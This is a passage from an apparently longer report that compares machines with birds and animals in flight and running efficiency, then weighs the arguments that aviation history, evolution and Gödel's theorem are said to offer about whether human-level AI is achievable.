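In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, an unmanned solar-powered aircraft, to its comparison. The aircraft has a wingspan of 25 metres and flies at an average altitude of 21 kilometres, according to Airbus' *Zephyr S set to break aircraft world endurance record* (2018). It scored 111.7 kg·m/J for mass moved and 1,490 m/kJ for distance alone. Its score for mass moved was between 37 and 80 times the albatross's, which put a machine ahead on a measure where animals had led. The monarch butterfly still went roughly 200 times as far per kilojoule.

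The reversal depends on how AI Impacts counted the Zephyr's energy. *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (AI Impacts, 2022) divides the flight's 56,000 km by about 37,600 kJ, the energy stored in 24 kg of batteries at 435 watt-hours per kilogram. But that is a single charge, and the solar panels recharged the batteries every day. The page also gives the flight's duration as 26 days, but the account it cites, the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022), reports 64 days for this flight and just under 26 days for the previous record.

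If the Zephyr used one full battery charge every night, it used about 2.4 million kJ over 64 nights, and its scores fall to 23 m/kJ and 1.7 kg·m/J. The second figure is within the albatross's range, but it leaves out the energy that the motors drew directly from the panels by day. If that equalled the energy from the battery, the Zephyr would score about 0.9 kg·m/J, below the albatross and slightly above the 747.

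| | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.0078 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Zephyr S, one battery charge for the whole flight | 111.7 | 1,490 |
| Zephyr S, one battery charge per night | 1.7 | 23 |

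The electricity a Zephyr gets from sunlight should count towards its score, even if sunlight is as free as wind, because its motors turn that electricity into thrust much as an albatross's muscles turn food into movement. The albatross's score includes all the food energy it uses, even from fish it catches on the way. If only one charge is counted, the Zephyr's score also rises with the length of the flight. AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025) reports that a Zephyr stayed up for more than 67 days in 2025, and every extra day would have improved its score without making it any more efficient.

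Under the formula, a score of 111.7 kg·m/J would require a lift-to-drag ratio of about 1,100, even if the motors and propellers wasted no energy. The best gliders reach about 70. Once the recharging is included, no machine in the study clearly beats the albatross for mass moved, and none comes near the monarch for distance.

AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence, partly because it looked at few fliers and none of them evolved or was built purely to maximise either measure. The scores also include the flier's own mass, although an airline is paid only for what it carries. If only the load is counted, the 747 scores about 0.13 kg·m/J when carrying 60 tonnes. An albatross carrying one kilogram of fish to its chick would score 0.24, although the 747's load is 60,000 times as heavy.

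### Why animals outran robots

Researchers have compared running in more detail, measuring the parts of animals and robots as well as the whole. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) reports that animals outperform legged robots in range, agility and robustness. Robustness here means how well an animal or robot maintains its range and agility when it or its surroundings change.

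A robot called Ranger walked 65 km on one battery charge in about 31 hours. It used half as much energy as a walking person for each unit of weight and distance, but it needed a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. The fastest robots approached the speeds of animals of similar size on regular ground and fell further behind on rough or soft ground. Animals also cope with changes that would stop a robot. A horse grows to 20 times its weight as a foal, a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight, and many lizards and insects can shed a limb or tail and keep running.

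Burden and colleagues then divided animals and robots into five subsystems and looked for the parts responsible. The table gives the main figures, which apply mostly to runners heavier than a kilogram.

| Subsystem | Where engineered parts lead | Where biological parts lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and a petrol tank refills about ten times as fast as an animal can digest food | Fat yields more than twice as much usable energy per kilogram as petrol in an engine, and 50 times as much as a battery |
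| Frame | For its weight, carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone and about 10 times as strong | Bone has fine internal structures that stop cracks from spreading |
| Actuation (muscles or motors) | Motors can produce ten or more times as much power per kilogram, and over 90 per cent efficiency compared with about 30 for muscle | Muscle produces 2 to 5 times as much torque per kilogram as a motor without gears |
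| Sensing | Strain gauges can detect far smaller deformations | A person has about 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors, while robots usually have a handful of sensors |
| Control | Signals take at least 1,000 times as long in nerves as in a network cable, after adjusting for body size | Brains have vastly more neurons and connections than artificial networks of spiking neurons |

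Some of the biological advantages are easy to remove. Adding suitable gears and springs to a motor closes the torque gap at the scale of vertebrates, although cockroach-sized robots remain at a disadvantage. Cameras and eyes are roughly equal, since both can have a similar number of light detectors and register single photons. Energy storage is a more serious problem, but the review finds no known fundamental barrier to a power source better than fat and metabolism. It is also unclear how large a brain is needed for running. Some parasitic wasps can fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

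Engineered parts mostly matched or beat biological ones, and the few exceptions explained only some of the difference between whole animals and whole robots. Burden and colleagues imagine a runner built from the best parts of either kind, including fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, fast cables and an enormous brain. They suspect that engineers still could not make it as agile or robust as an animal, even in a computer simulation where nothing broke. This thought experiment shows only what experienced roboticists expect. The comparison of parts is also informal, because the researchers found no principled way to average such different measurements and chose examples they considered representative.

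By elimination, the review attributes robots' shortfall to integration, the work of making parts function well together. Engineers have few good measures of agility or robustness to improve against. Parts also impose trade-offs on one another, and combining them can produce behavior that nobody could have predicted from the parts alone. In CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet)*, review co-author Kaushik Jayaram gives the example of HAMR-Jr, a robot small enough to fit on a penny. It is very fast forwards and backwards, but it moves less well sideways or over bumps, which cockroaches manage without trouble. The number of possible designs makes integration even harder. With only 20 design choices and 10 options for each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible robots, far too many to build and test.

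Burden and colleagues estimate that animals have had between 1,000 and 10 million times as many generations as robots in which to improve. But a cheetah cannot inherit an improvement that arose in a cockroach, whereas engineers can copy a good part from one robot to the next and let many robots share what they learn. Burden and colleagues predict that legged robots will one day outrun animals.

### Has the gap closed?

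Humanoid robots got much faster on flat ground between 2025 and 2026. Beijing held a half-marathon for them in 2025, and only six of the 21 entrants finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. In April 2026, a robot made by the phone company Honor steered itself and won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (Live Science, *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon*, 2026). That was faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Honor's robot pumped liquid past its joint motors to keep them cool. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of the robots ran without remote control, that one fell at the line and that another hit a barrier.

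The robot Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres at Beijing's first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025 in 21.50 seconds. At the second games, in August 2026, it ran a heat in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). Four days later it won the final in 8.64 seconds. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots also beat the men's records for the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the high jump, though under their own rules and conditions.

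Stopping was harder than sprinting. After the heat, Tiangong Ultra and Honor's robot Lightning both crashed into a padded mat, and Lightning was carried off on a stretcher. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), the roboticist Dennis Hong called the sprint a significant milestone but said a harder question is whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, recover from mistakes and carry on working.

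RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, ran a marathon on one battery charge in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds. It used less energy per kilogram and metre than an average human runner. In Krywko's *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, the engineer Katie Byl points out that the humanoid robots that raced in China had needed several battery changes. She also says that RAIBO2 was "basically running blind" because it had a camera but no software to interpret the road, so a person steered it by remote control.

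In 2024, a review by Burden and colleagues reported that animals were faster than robots at every size. Robots have since outrun people on flat tracks, but people are slow compared with many other animals. A cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds in 2012. The new robot records were set on roads and tracks, so they don't affect most of the review's comparison. A robot that wins a sprint may still be much worse than a goat at crossing a hillside, especially with a heavy load or an injured leg.

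Racing drones have made similar progress in the air. In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat champion human pilots through a course of gates in Abu Dhabi, flying at up to about 95 km/h. The pilots were also flying drones, so the race compared a computer's control with a person's, not a machine with a bird. In the same year a home-built quadcopter flew at more than 550 km/h, well above the falcon's record, though its battery could sustain such speeds only briefly. A closer comparison with birds would be a chase through a wood after moving prey, which is how a goshawk hunts.

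### What no aircraft does

A goshawk also lands among leaves and twigs, heals small wounds, feeds itself and raises young. No aircraft does all of this, although engineers have imitated parts of it. A group at Stanford University gave a drone legs modelled on a peregrine's, which let it grip a branch. The Zephyr gathers its own energy and has stayed in the air for 67 days, but common swifts can stay up for ten months, catching insects as they fly. The Zephyr also cannot repair a damaged wing or build a copy of itself.

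Nuber and Stein (2025), in *Biological Engineering*, write that fixed-wing aircraft far exceed anything in nature in speed and size but remain limited in hovering and manoeuvring. Engineers also struggle to reproduce natural abilities such as self-repair and the way a gecko's feet stay sticky on dirty surfaces.

These abilities limit how well a body can do other things. Burden and colleagues point out that an animal has to grow from a single cell, repair its own body and carry everything it needs to reproduce, whereas a factory can make and repair robots. A 747 would be a much worse airliner if it had to grow from a single cell. Growing and healing are also not among the tasks a machine must do to match human ability, though crossing rough ground with a load is.

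Whether machines or living things perform better depends on the measure. Machines win most clearly when only one measure counts, because their designers can sacrifice everything else. For example, Honor makes a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands, but it gave its half-marathon winner simple blades instead of hands to reduce air resistance. That robot beat the human record by almost seven minutes, but it could not have done a manual task such as tying shoelaces.

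## What does the success of aircraft show about artificial intelligence?

People compared thinking machines with flying machines when computers could still do very little. In the early 1960s, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, opened his essay "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" with Leonardo da Vinci's remark that a bird is an instrument working by mathematical law, and that people can build such an instrument. Leonardo's own flying machines would not have flown, but by Armer's time passenger jets were crossing the Atlantic.

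In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that a machine able to think would extend the mind as engines had extended our muscles. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes another passage he wrote in 1976, which points out that birds, bats and insects had shown flight to be possible long before people managed it. Moravec thought the existence of intelligent animals should make us equally confident about AI. Today the website AISafety.info, which introduces newcomers to AI safety, lists aeroplanes that are faster than us alongside bulldozers that are stronger, and predicts that machines will overtake us at general problem-solving too.

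People draw three different conclusions from the success of aircraft, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others:

- Biology is not the upper limit of what machines can do.
- A machine does not have to copy biology.
- The brain's complexity is no evidence that AI is hard to build.

### Is biology an upper limit?

Airliners fly faster than any bird, so evolution's products are not always the best that physics allows. AISafety.info gives some reasons why machines should be able to surpass brains too. Brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. Signals can travel millions of times faster in a digital computer than in a brain. Evolution also cannot plan ahead, and humans are only the first generally intelligent species it happened to produce.

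But a machine can beat living things on some measures without matching them on all. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, think the comparison with aircraft fails for this reason. Many AI researchers are trying to achieve human-level intelligence, but aeronautical engineers never tried to achieve "bird-level" flight. An aircraft that could fly as well as a bird would have to be able to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch. Airliners can't do this, and they don't need to in order to carry passengers between cities.

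Critics of the comparison also point out that every aircraft is specialized. A helicopter hovers, a glider soars and a jet flies fast, but no single machine does everything that a dragonfly or an eagle does in the air. Building separate machines that together cover every task is different from building one machine that can do them all. If AI followed the history of flight exactly, we would end up with many excellent special-purpose programs but no AGI.

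One reply is that nobody has seriously tried to build a general flyer because there is no market for one. A customer who wants parcels delivered has no use for a drone that also catches fish. The absence of such a machine is therefore poor evidence that it is impossible, though this doesn't show that it is possible. Several large companies are trying to build general AI, so a long run of failures there would be stronger evidence of impossibility than the lack of a general flyer is.

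Another reply is that generality may not matter much. In one parody of AI scepticism, pigeons' jobs carrying messages are safe because no aeroplane has ever thrown a goat off a cliff and eaten it, as eagles do. The parody is a good answer to anyone who thinks that narrow machines can't change the world, but not to someone who doubts that a machine could match people at every task, because that doubt is about the abilities narrow machines lack.

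The first conclusion is therefore still a valid reply to people who think that nothing artificial can surpass what evolution has made, but it does not show that a machine could match every human ability.

### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

AI researchers often justify not studying brains by pointing out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Building Artificial Intelligence?*, finds this argument ironic, because people learned that flapping was unnecessary by watching eagles soar on rising air. Zador and colleagues also point out that the pioneers of aviation studied birds. Otto Lilienthal, who made some of the first successful glider flights in the 1890s, had written a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. Wilbur Wright worked out how to balance an aircraft after noticing that birds twist the tips of their wings.

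Aviation pioneers copied the curved wing of birds but not their feathers or flapping. AI researchers have also borrowed selectively from biology. According to Zador and colleagues, research on the visual system of cats inspired the convolutional network, a kind of neural network that detects the same small patterns all over an image. They also say that studies of how animals learn from reward inspired reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Neither method is a faithful copy of anything in a brain. The advice to study brains is therefore compatible with the claim that a machine need not copy one. Zador and colleagues expect their approach to lead eventually to machines that match people.

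Engineers can safely leave out parts of the original only if they can tell whether they have left out something essential. George illustrates the danger with a cartoon in which a flight researcher with no interest in birds writes down a mathematical goal for flight, works hard to achieve it, and ends up with a catapult. A catapult sends things through the air and is sometimes more useful than a bird, but it does not fly, and improving it will not change that.

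Aviation had good ways of noticing such mistakes. The Wright brothers calculated lift with the formula

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*<sup>2</sup> × *C*<sub>L</sub>,

where *S* is the area of the wing, *V* its speed through the air, *C*<sub>L</sub> a number that depends on its shape and angle, and *k* a constant for the pressure of moving air. Engineers had used 0.005 for *k* since the eighteenth century, with speeds in miles per hour and lift in pounds per square foot. The brothers' gliders of 1900 and 1901 lifted far less than the formula predicted. They went back to their measurements, found that *k* was about 0.0033, and tested small model wings in a wind tunnel to get better values for the shape. The old constant had exaggerated lift by half, and they could find this out because lift is something that one can weigh.

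Intelligence has no unit like the pound, so researchers use benchmarks, and George describes how one misled them. A network had learned to play the video game *Breakout* at what its makers called human level, but when George's group changed the brightness of the screen, which people would hardly notice, the network played dramatically worse. George would reserve the term "human-level" for tests in which a system learns from few examples and handles both situations unlike its training and new tasks or questions.

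If flight is any guide, the lack of a theory seems less serious to me than it may sound. A satisfactory theory of lift came after the aeroplane. In 1918, when thousands of aircraft were already fighting over France, Ludwig Prandtl published his mathematical account of how wings of finite length produce lift.

 

The lack of an agreed measure of intelligence is a bigger handicap, but human performance provides a rough standard. Engineers can give a person and a machine any particular task and compare the results, as long as the test includes the kinds of surprises the job would bring. So the second conclusion holds too. A machine need not copy the brain, but engineers who ignore brains are more likely to build one that reproduces some results of intelligence without the underlying ability, much as a catapult can put an object in the air but can't fly.

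### Is the brain's complexity evidence that AI is hard?

Sceptics often list ways in which brains are more complicated than artificial neural networks. Brains contain many kinds of chemical messenger, probably don't learn by the method that trains artificial networks, and can partly reorganise themselves after an injury. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that facts like these are almost no evidence that powerful AI is far away.

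Kokotajlo imagines an argument in the late 1800s between two people called Shorty and Longs. Shorty expects a flying machine soon after engines deliver as much power for their weight as bird muscles. Longs objects that nobody knows how birds soar long distances without flapping or how they keep their balance, that tiny movements of air between the feathers may be essential, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce a bird. Longs was right that birds were mysterious, but the Wright brothers still flew in 1903. Kokotajlo then has the same two people argue about AI, with Shorty expecting human-level AI within a few years of engineers being able to train a neural network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

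To check the story about flight, Kokotajlo's assistant Amogh Nanjajjar collected the power and weight of historical engines, and the two of them plotted the power-to-weight ratio against time. The ratio rose over the years, and the first powered flight came at about the time it reached the level of bird muscle. Before he saw any data, Kokotajlo had guessed that this ratio was the key. He concludes that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

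The history of 1903 supports only part of this. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed roughly 80 kg. Their rival Samuel Langley's engine produced 52 horsepower and weighed about 94 kg, giving it nearly four times as much power per kilogram. Langley's aircraft still fell into the Potomac River twice that year, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew, so a good engine was clearly not enough. But somebody solved the remaining problems soon after good engines appeared, as Shorty predicted. Kokotajlo admits that the data are incomplete and calls the whole case weak evidence about AI because it is a single example.

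His reasoning about complexity does not depend on the graph. Let "easy" mean that a fairly simple design would be enough for powerful AI, and "hard" that it would not. By Bayes' rule, the odds after learning that the brain is complex are

P(easy | complex brain) / P(hard | complex brain) = [P(complex brain | easy) / P(complex brain | hard)] × [P(easy) / P(hard)].

If evolution would have produced a complex brain in either case, the fraction in the first square brackets is about one, so learning that the brain is complex barely changes the odds.

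Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect a complex brain even if a simple one ten times as large would work just as well. The larger brain would use ten times as much energy and make birth even more dangerous. A simple brain might also need a much longer childhood to learn everything, when predators could kill the animal, so evolution favors instincts. Evolution already tests millions of individuals over millions of generations, so clever refinements need almost no extra testing. Some of the complexity may also exist to make animals want food, safety and offspring rather than to increase their ability.

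These reasons are persuasive, but they probably don't raise the fraction to one. The brain would certainly be complicated if only complicated designs worked, whereas evolution might sometimes have kept a simple design if simple ones worked too. The brain's complexity is therefore slight evidence that AI is hard.

### How far does brute force go?

Shorty's forecast also relies on brute force, meaning the use of more power or computation in place of better ideas. Kokotajlo claims that with more power a wider range of designs will work, which makes it easier to find one. He does not think that enlarging a bad design makes it work. Leonardo's flying machine, for example, would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times as strong.

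As an example, he described a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to steady it. He has since admitted that this was a mistake, because a low centre of gravity does not steady a craft whose rotors tilt with it. Extra power simplified the wings but did not solve the problem of control. Modern quadcopters can fly with four simple rotors only because electronic sensors and a small computer correct their balance many times a second.

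AI researchers were already having this dispute in 1976, when Moravec argued that computers needed far more raw power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) disputes this. The note is filed under the initials JMC, presumably those of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. JMC doubted that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Both men were partly right, since neural networks became useful when computers grew much faster, as Moravec would have expected, but researchers also had to find better ways to design and train them.

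Whether AI has already reached Shorty's milestone depends on the measure, which Kokotajlo deliberately left vague. Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second was more likely than not enough to match a brain. At that rate, 30 years of experience, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Published estimates for the largest training runs passed that figure some years ago. But if size means the number of adjustable connections, the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and the neural networks whose size is public are much smaller.

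Kokotajlo accepts that an argument from some feature of the brain can be good, but it has to show that powerful AI needs the feature and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough computing power. His example is data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A machine that learned slowly could still drive lorries, for which there is plenty of data, but it might never learn to run a company, because the world would change before it had made enough mistakes to learn from. Larger networks learn from fewer examples, but the improvement may not be enough to match people. Kokotajlo thinks this is a good argument but does not accept it yet, because he suspects that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft needed the energy efficiency of birds, or that control in the air was decades away.

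His conclusion is about transformative AI, which would change the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did but need not do everything that people do. AGI, as this report defines it, has to match people at every task. An aeroplane could do without a bird's efficiency because efficiency was only a means to an end. But learning a new job from a few weeks' experience is itself something that people do, so AGI must be able to do it too. Sceptics who point to a missing ability of this kind have identified work still to be done, but they have not shown that it is impossible.

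The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to argue for the opposite forecast. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares present AI to the aeroplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and holidays, but no improvement to an aeroplane would have taken anyone to the Moon. Getting there took rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks acknowledges that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them.

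Brooks adds that we don't know how deep our "gravity well" is. The stronger a planet's pull, the faster a rocket must go to reach orbit, and the fuel it needs grows exponentially with that speed. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed *u* and the rocket has to reach speed *v*, its mass with fuel must be e<sup>*v*/*u*</sup> times its mass without. Reaching a low orbit round the Earth takes about 7.9 km/s, and with an exhaust speed of 4 km/s the ratio is about 7. Brooks's example is a planet of the same density and four times the diameter, where the required speed is four times as high and the ratio is about 2,700. Someone who knew nothing about rockets could not have said which kind of planet we lived on, and Brooks thinks we are equally ignorant about intelligence.

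This is a fair warning about present methods, but it is no argument for a barrier in principle, since people did reach the Moon. Two thoughtful people can use the same history to support opposite forecasts, which also suggests that the history can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. The third conclusion is right only in a weaker form. Complexity by itself is very little evidence that AI is hard, but a particular human ability that no machine has may be good evidence.

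### If evolution did it blindly, can engineers do it?

Moravec also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument. In one, evolution's success shows that the problem can't be extremely difficult, whatever method engineers use. In the other, engineers would repeat evolution inside a computer by letting programs vary and keeping the best.

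Repeating evolution in full would take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals, mostly insects, have about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons between them. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to perform

10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second.

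Shulman and Bostrom's own range, which allows for simpler and more detailed models, is 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. Even the bottom of that range is at least a hundred million times what a million of today's best AI chips could provide. Engineers could need far less computation, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and much of it went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they have no good way to tell which.

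George suspects that evolving intelligence could be harder for us than it was for nature. Evolution worked with proteins and cells, which already obeyed the physics of the world the animals had to live in, while a program starts with neither the materials nor the physics. Today's large language models avoid the problem by learning from text that intelligent beings have already written.

Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, and our existence does not show this. Suppose a million planets have life, and consider two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first. On the "easy" hypothesis, intelligent beings evolve on 100,000 of the planets, and on the "hard" hypothesis, they evolve on only one. If an outside visitor picked one of these planets at random and found intelligent beings there, the odds would shift to 100,000 to 1 in favour of "easy".

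Our planet is not a random sample, because only planets with intelligent life have anyone to ask the question. Everyone who asks it therefore finds that intelligence evolved on their own planet. The probability of that observation is 1 under both hypotheses, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1/1 and the odds stay even. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. The effect would be the same if intelligence arose on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

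Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, which treats each of us as a random sample from all the observers who exist. Some add another rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, under which our existence is evidence for hypotheses that predict more observers like us. In the example, that restores the odds of 100,000 to 1 for "easy". But the rule also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many such observers has to become certain that it is real.

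### Evidence that escapes the selection effect

Observers are bound to find that whatever their existence required has happened at least once, but not that anything else has. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to hunt. Suppose it is equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on 100 per cent of them. Since people could have existed without bats, finding echolocation on Earth favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1 and raises its probability from 50 to about 99 per cent.

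Clever animals outside our line of descent are similar evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems and can remember, use tools and signal to one another by sight. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, had no training but bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

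These cases suggest that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain did not take extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about getting from there to human intelligence. In a set of slides, Shulman lists the possibilities that remain. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, or the step up from chimpanzees, crows and octopuses may be the hard one. The wormlike ancestor may also have had a nervous system that happened to be unusually easy to extend, in which case all its clever descendants share a single piece of luck. No second species has reached our level, but that is little evidence that reaching it is hard, because the first species to do so may prevent others from following, and people have already wiped out many large animals.

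The timing of evolution gives further clues. A step is hard if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Therefore, among planets that complete all of them within the habitable period *T*, the fraction that finish by time *t* is about (*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of roughly 5.5 billion, so *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would have finished as early as ours did. With a hundred, about one in five billion would have.

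If this model is right, our ancestors may have needed several lucky evolutionary steps, but not hundreds. The model also implies that at most one of these hard steps is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Even one could be an obstacle to AI if it was the step that gave us language. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the same dates that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to have appeared much earlier in the Earth's history. In his view, our late arrival suggests that most planets like ours never produce intelligent life.

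Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't refute it. Whether the Earth was lucky matters a great deal if engineers have to search for intelligence from nothing. It matters much less if they can study an existing brain, because being unlikely to evolve doesn't make a brain harder to copy. Even if human intelligence arose only once in the universe, its rarity would not be a barrier in principle.

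### Natural examples that engineers have not matched

Kokotajlo wants to know whether flight is typical of cases in which people set out to build something that nature already had. Nitrogen fixation is a similar case. Bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use, and they do it at ordinary temperatures. Since 1913, factories have done the same at more than 400°C and very high pressure. This is the kind of brute force Kokotajlo has in mind, and fertilizer made this way feeds a large part of the world's population.

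Self-reproducing machines are a less encouraging case. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can copy itself in roughly an hour from sugar and simple salts. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how an abstract machine could copy itself, so self-copying is logically possible for a machine. Yet no manufactured machine can gather raw materials and build a full copy of itself from them. Some 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, but people still have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. Factories already produce machines cheaply, so there has been less reason to try than there was with flight. Even so, a lack of interest seems unlikely to fully explain why nobody has built such a machine in the nearly 80 years since von Neumann's work.

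Nuclear fusion has also been slow to develop. It powers the stars, and physicists have understood roughly how since the 1930s, but no fusion reactor supplies a town with electricity. A star holds its fuel together by its own gravity, which no power station can imitate. A star is also so big that it can run on very weak reactions, and the centre of the Sun gives off less heat per litre than a human brain.

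A natural example shows that something is possible under nature's conditions, but engineers may still need a very long time to achieve it under theirs. The brain is a more promising example than a star because it works at body temperature on about 20 watts, whereas a star needs enormous mass to sustain fusion.

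## Does Gödel's theorem put human reasoning beyond any machine?

The best-known attempt to prove a logical barrier starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which showed that every consistent system of rules for proving statements about whole numbers fails to prove some true ones. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that people can see those truths, so no machine can be a complete model of a human mind. Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians remain unconvinced, though they disagree about where the mistake lies.

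### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are the statements it starts from, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe counting, adding and multiplying whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check whether a given list is a proof.

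A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves everything, including 2 + 2 = 5. A system is sound if everything it proves is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states the two theorems roughly as follows, for any formal system F that contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic:

- First theorem: if F is consistent, there are statements in F's language that F can neither prove nor disprove.
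- Second theorem: if F is consistent, F cannot prove that F is consistent.

If F can't prove a true statement, one can add that statement as an axiom to get a stronger system that proves it, but there will be another true statement that the stronger system can't prove. So the theorems don't imply that some truths are unprovable by any means.

To prove the first theorem, Gödel built a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable in F". A simplified version of the construction has four steps.

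1. Give every formula and every list of formulas its own number. Statements about formulas then become statements about numbers.
2. Because checking a proof is mechanical, arithmetic can express "*y* is the number of a proof in F of formula number *x*", and F can settle every particular case.
3. Let A(*x*) be the formula "putting the number *x* into the blank in formula number *x* gives a sentence with no proof in F". This formula has a number too, say *a*. Putting *a* into its blank gives the sentence A(*a*), which is about the result of putting *a* into the blank in formula number *a*. That result is A(*a*) itself. Call this sentence G. F proves that G holds exactly when G has no proof in F.
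4. Suppose F proved G. F could check that proof, so it would also prove "G has a proof in F". But from G it would prove "G has no proof in F", and F would be inconsistent.

A consistent F therefore cannot prove G. So G is true, since G holds exactly when it has no proof in F. To show that F can't disprove G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove as long as F is consistent.

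This reasoning is elementary enough for F to carry it out. Writing Con(F) for the arithmetical statement that F is consistent, F itself proves

Con(F) → G.

If F could also prove Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. That gives the second theorem.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied the first theorem to machines that produce truths of arithmetic. His argument runs as follows.

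1. A machine has finitely many parts and follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence G as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot.
5. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

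Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Engineers could give it a rule for adding each new Gödel sentence in turn, but it would still be following a definite rule, so there would still be a Gödel sentence it couldn't prove. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who thinks the mind is a machine, has to name a particular machine, and Lucas then looks for a truth it cannot produce.

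In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which Lucas quotes, Turing had already replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that outdoing one machine is only a "petty triumph" because nobody could outdo all machines at once. Lucas answers that he doesn't need to outdo them all at once, because if each machine fails at something a mind can do, no machine can do everything a mind can.

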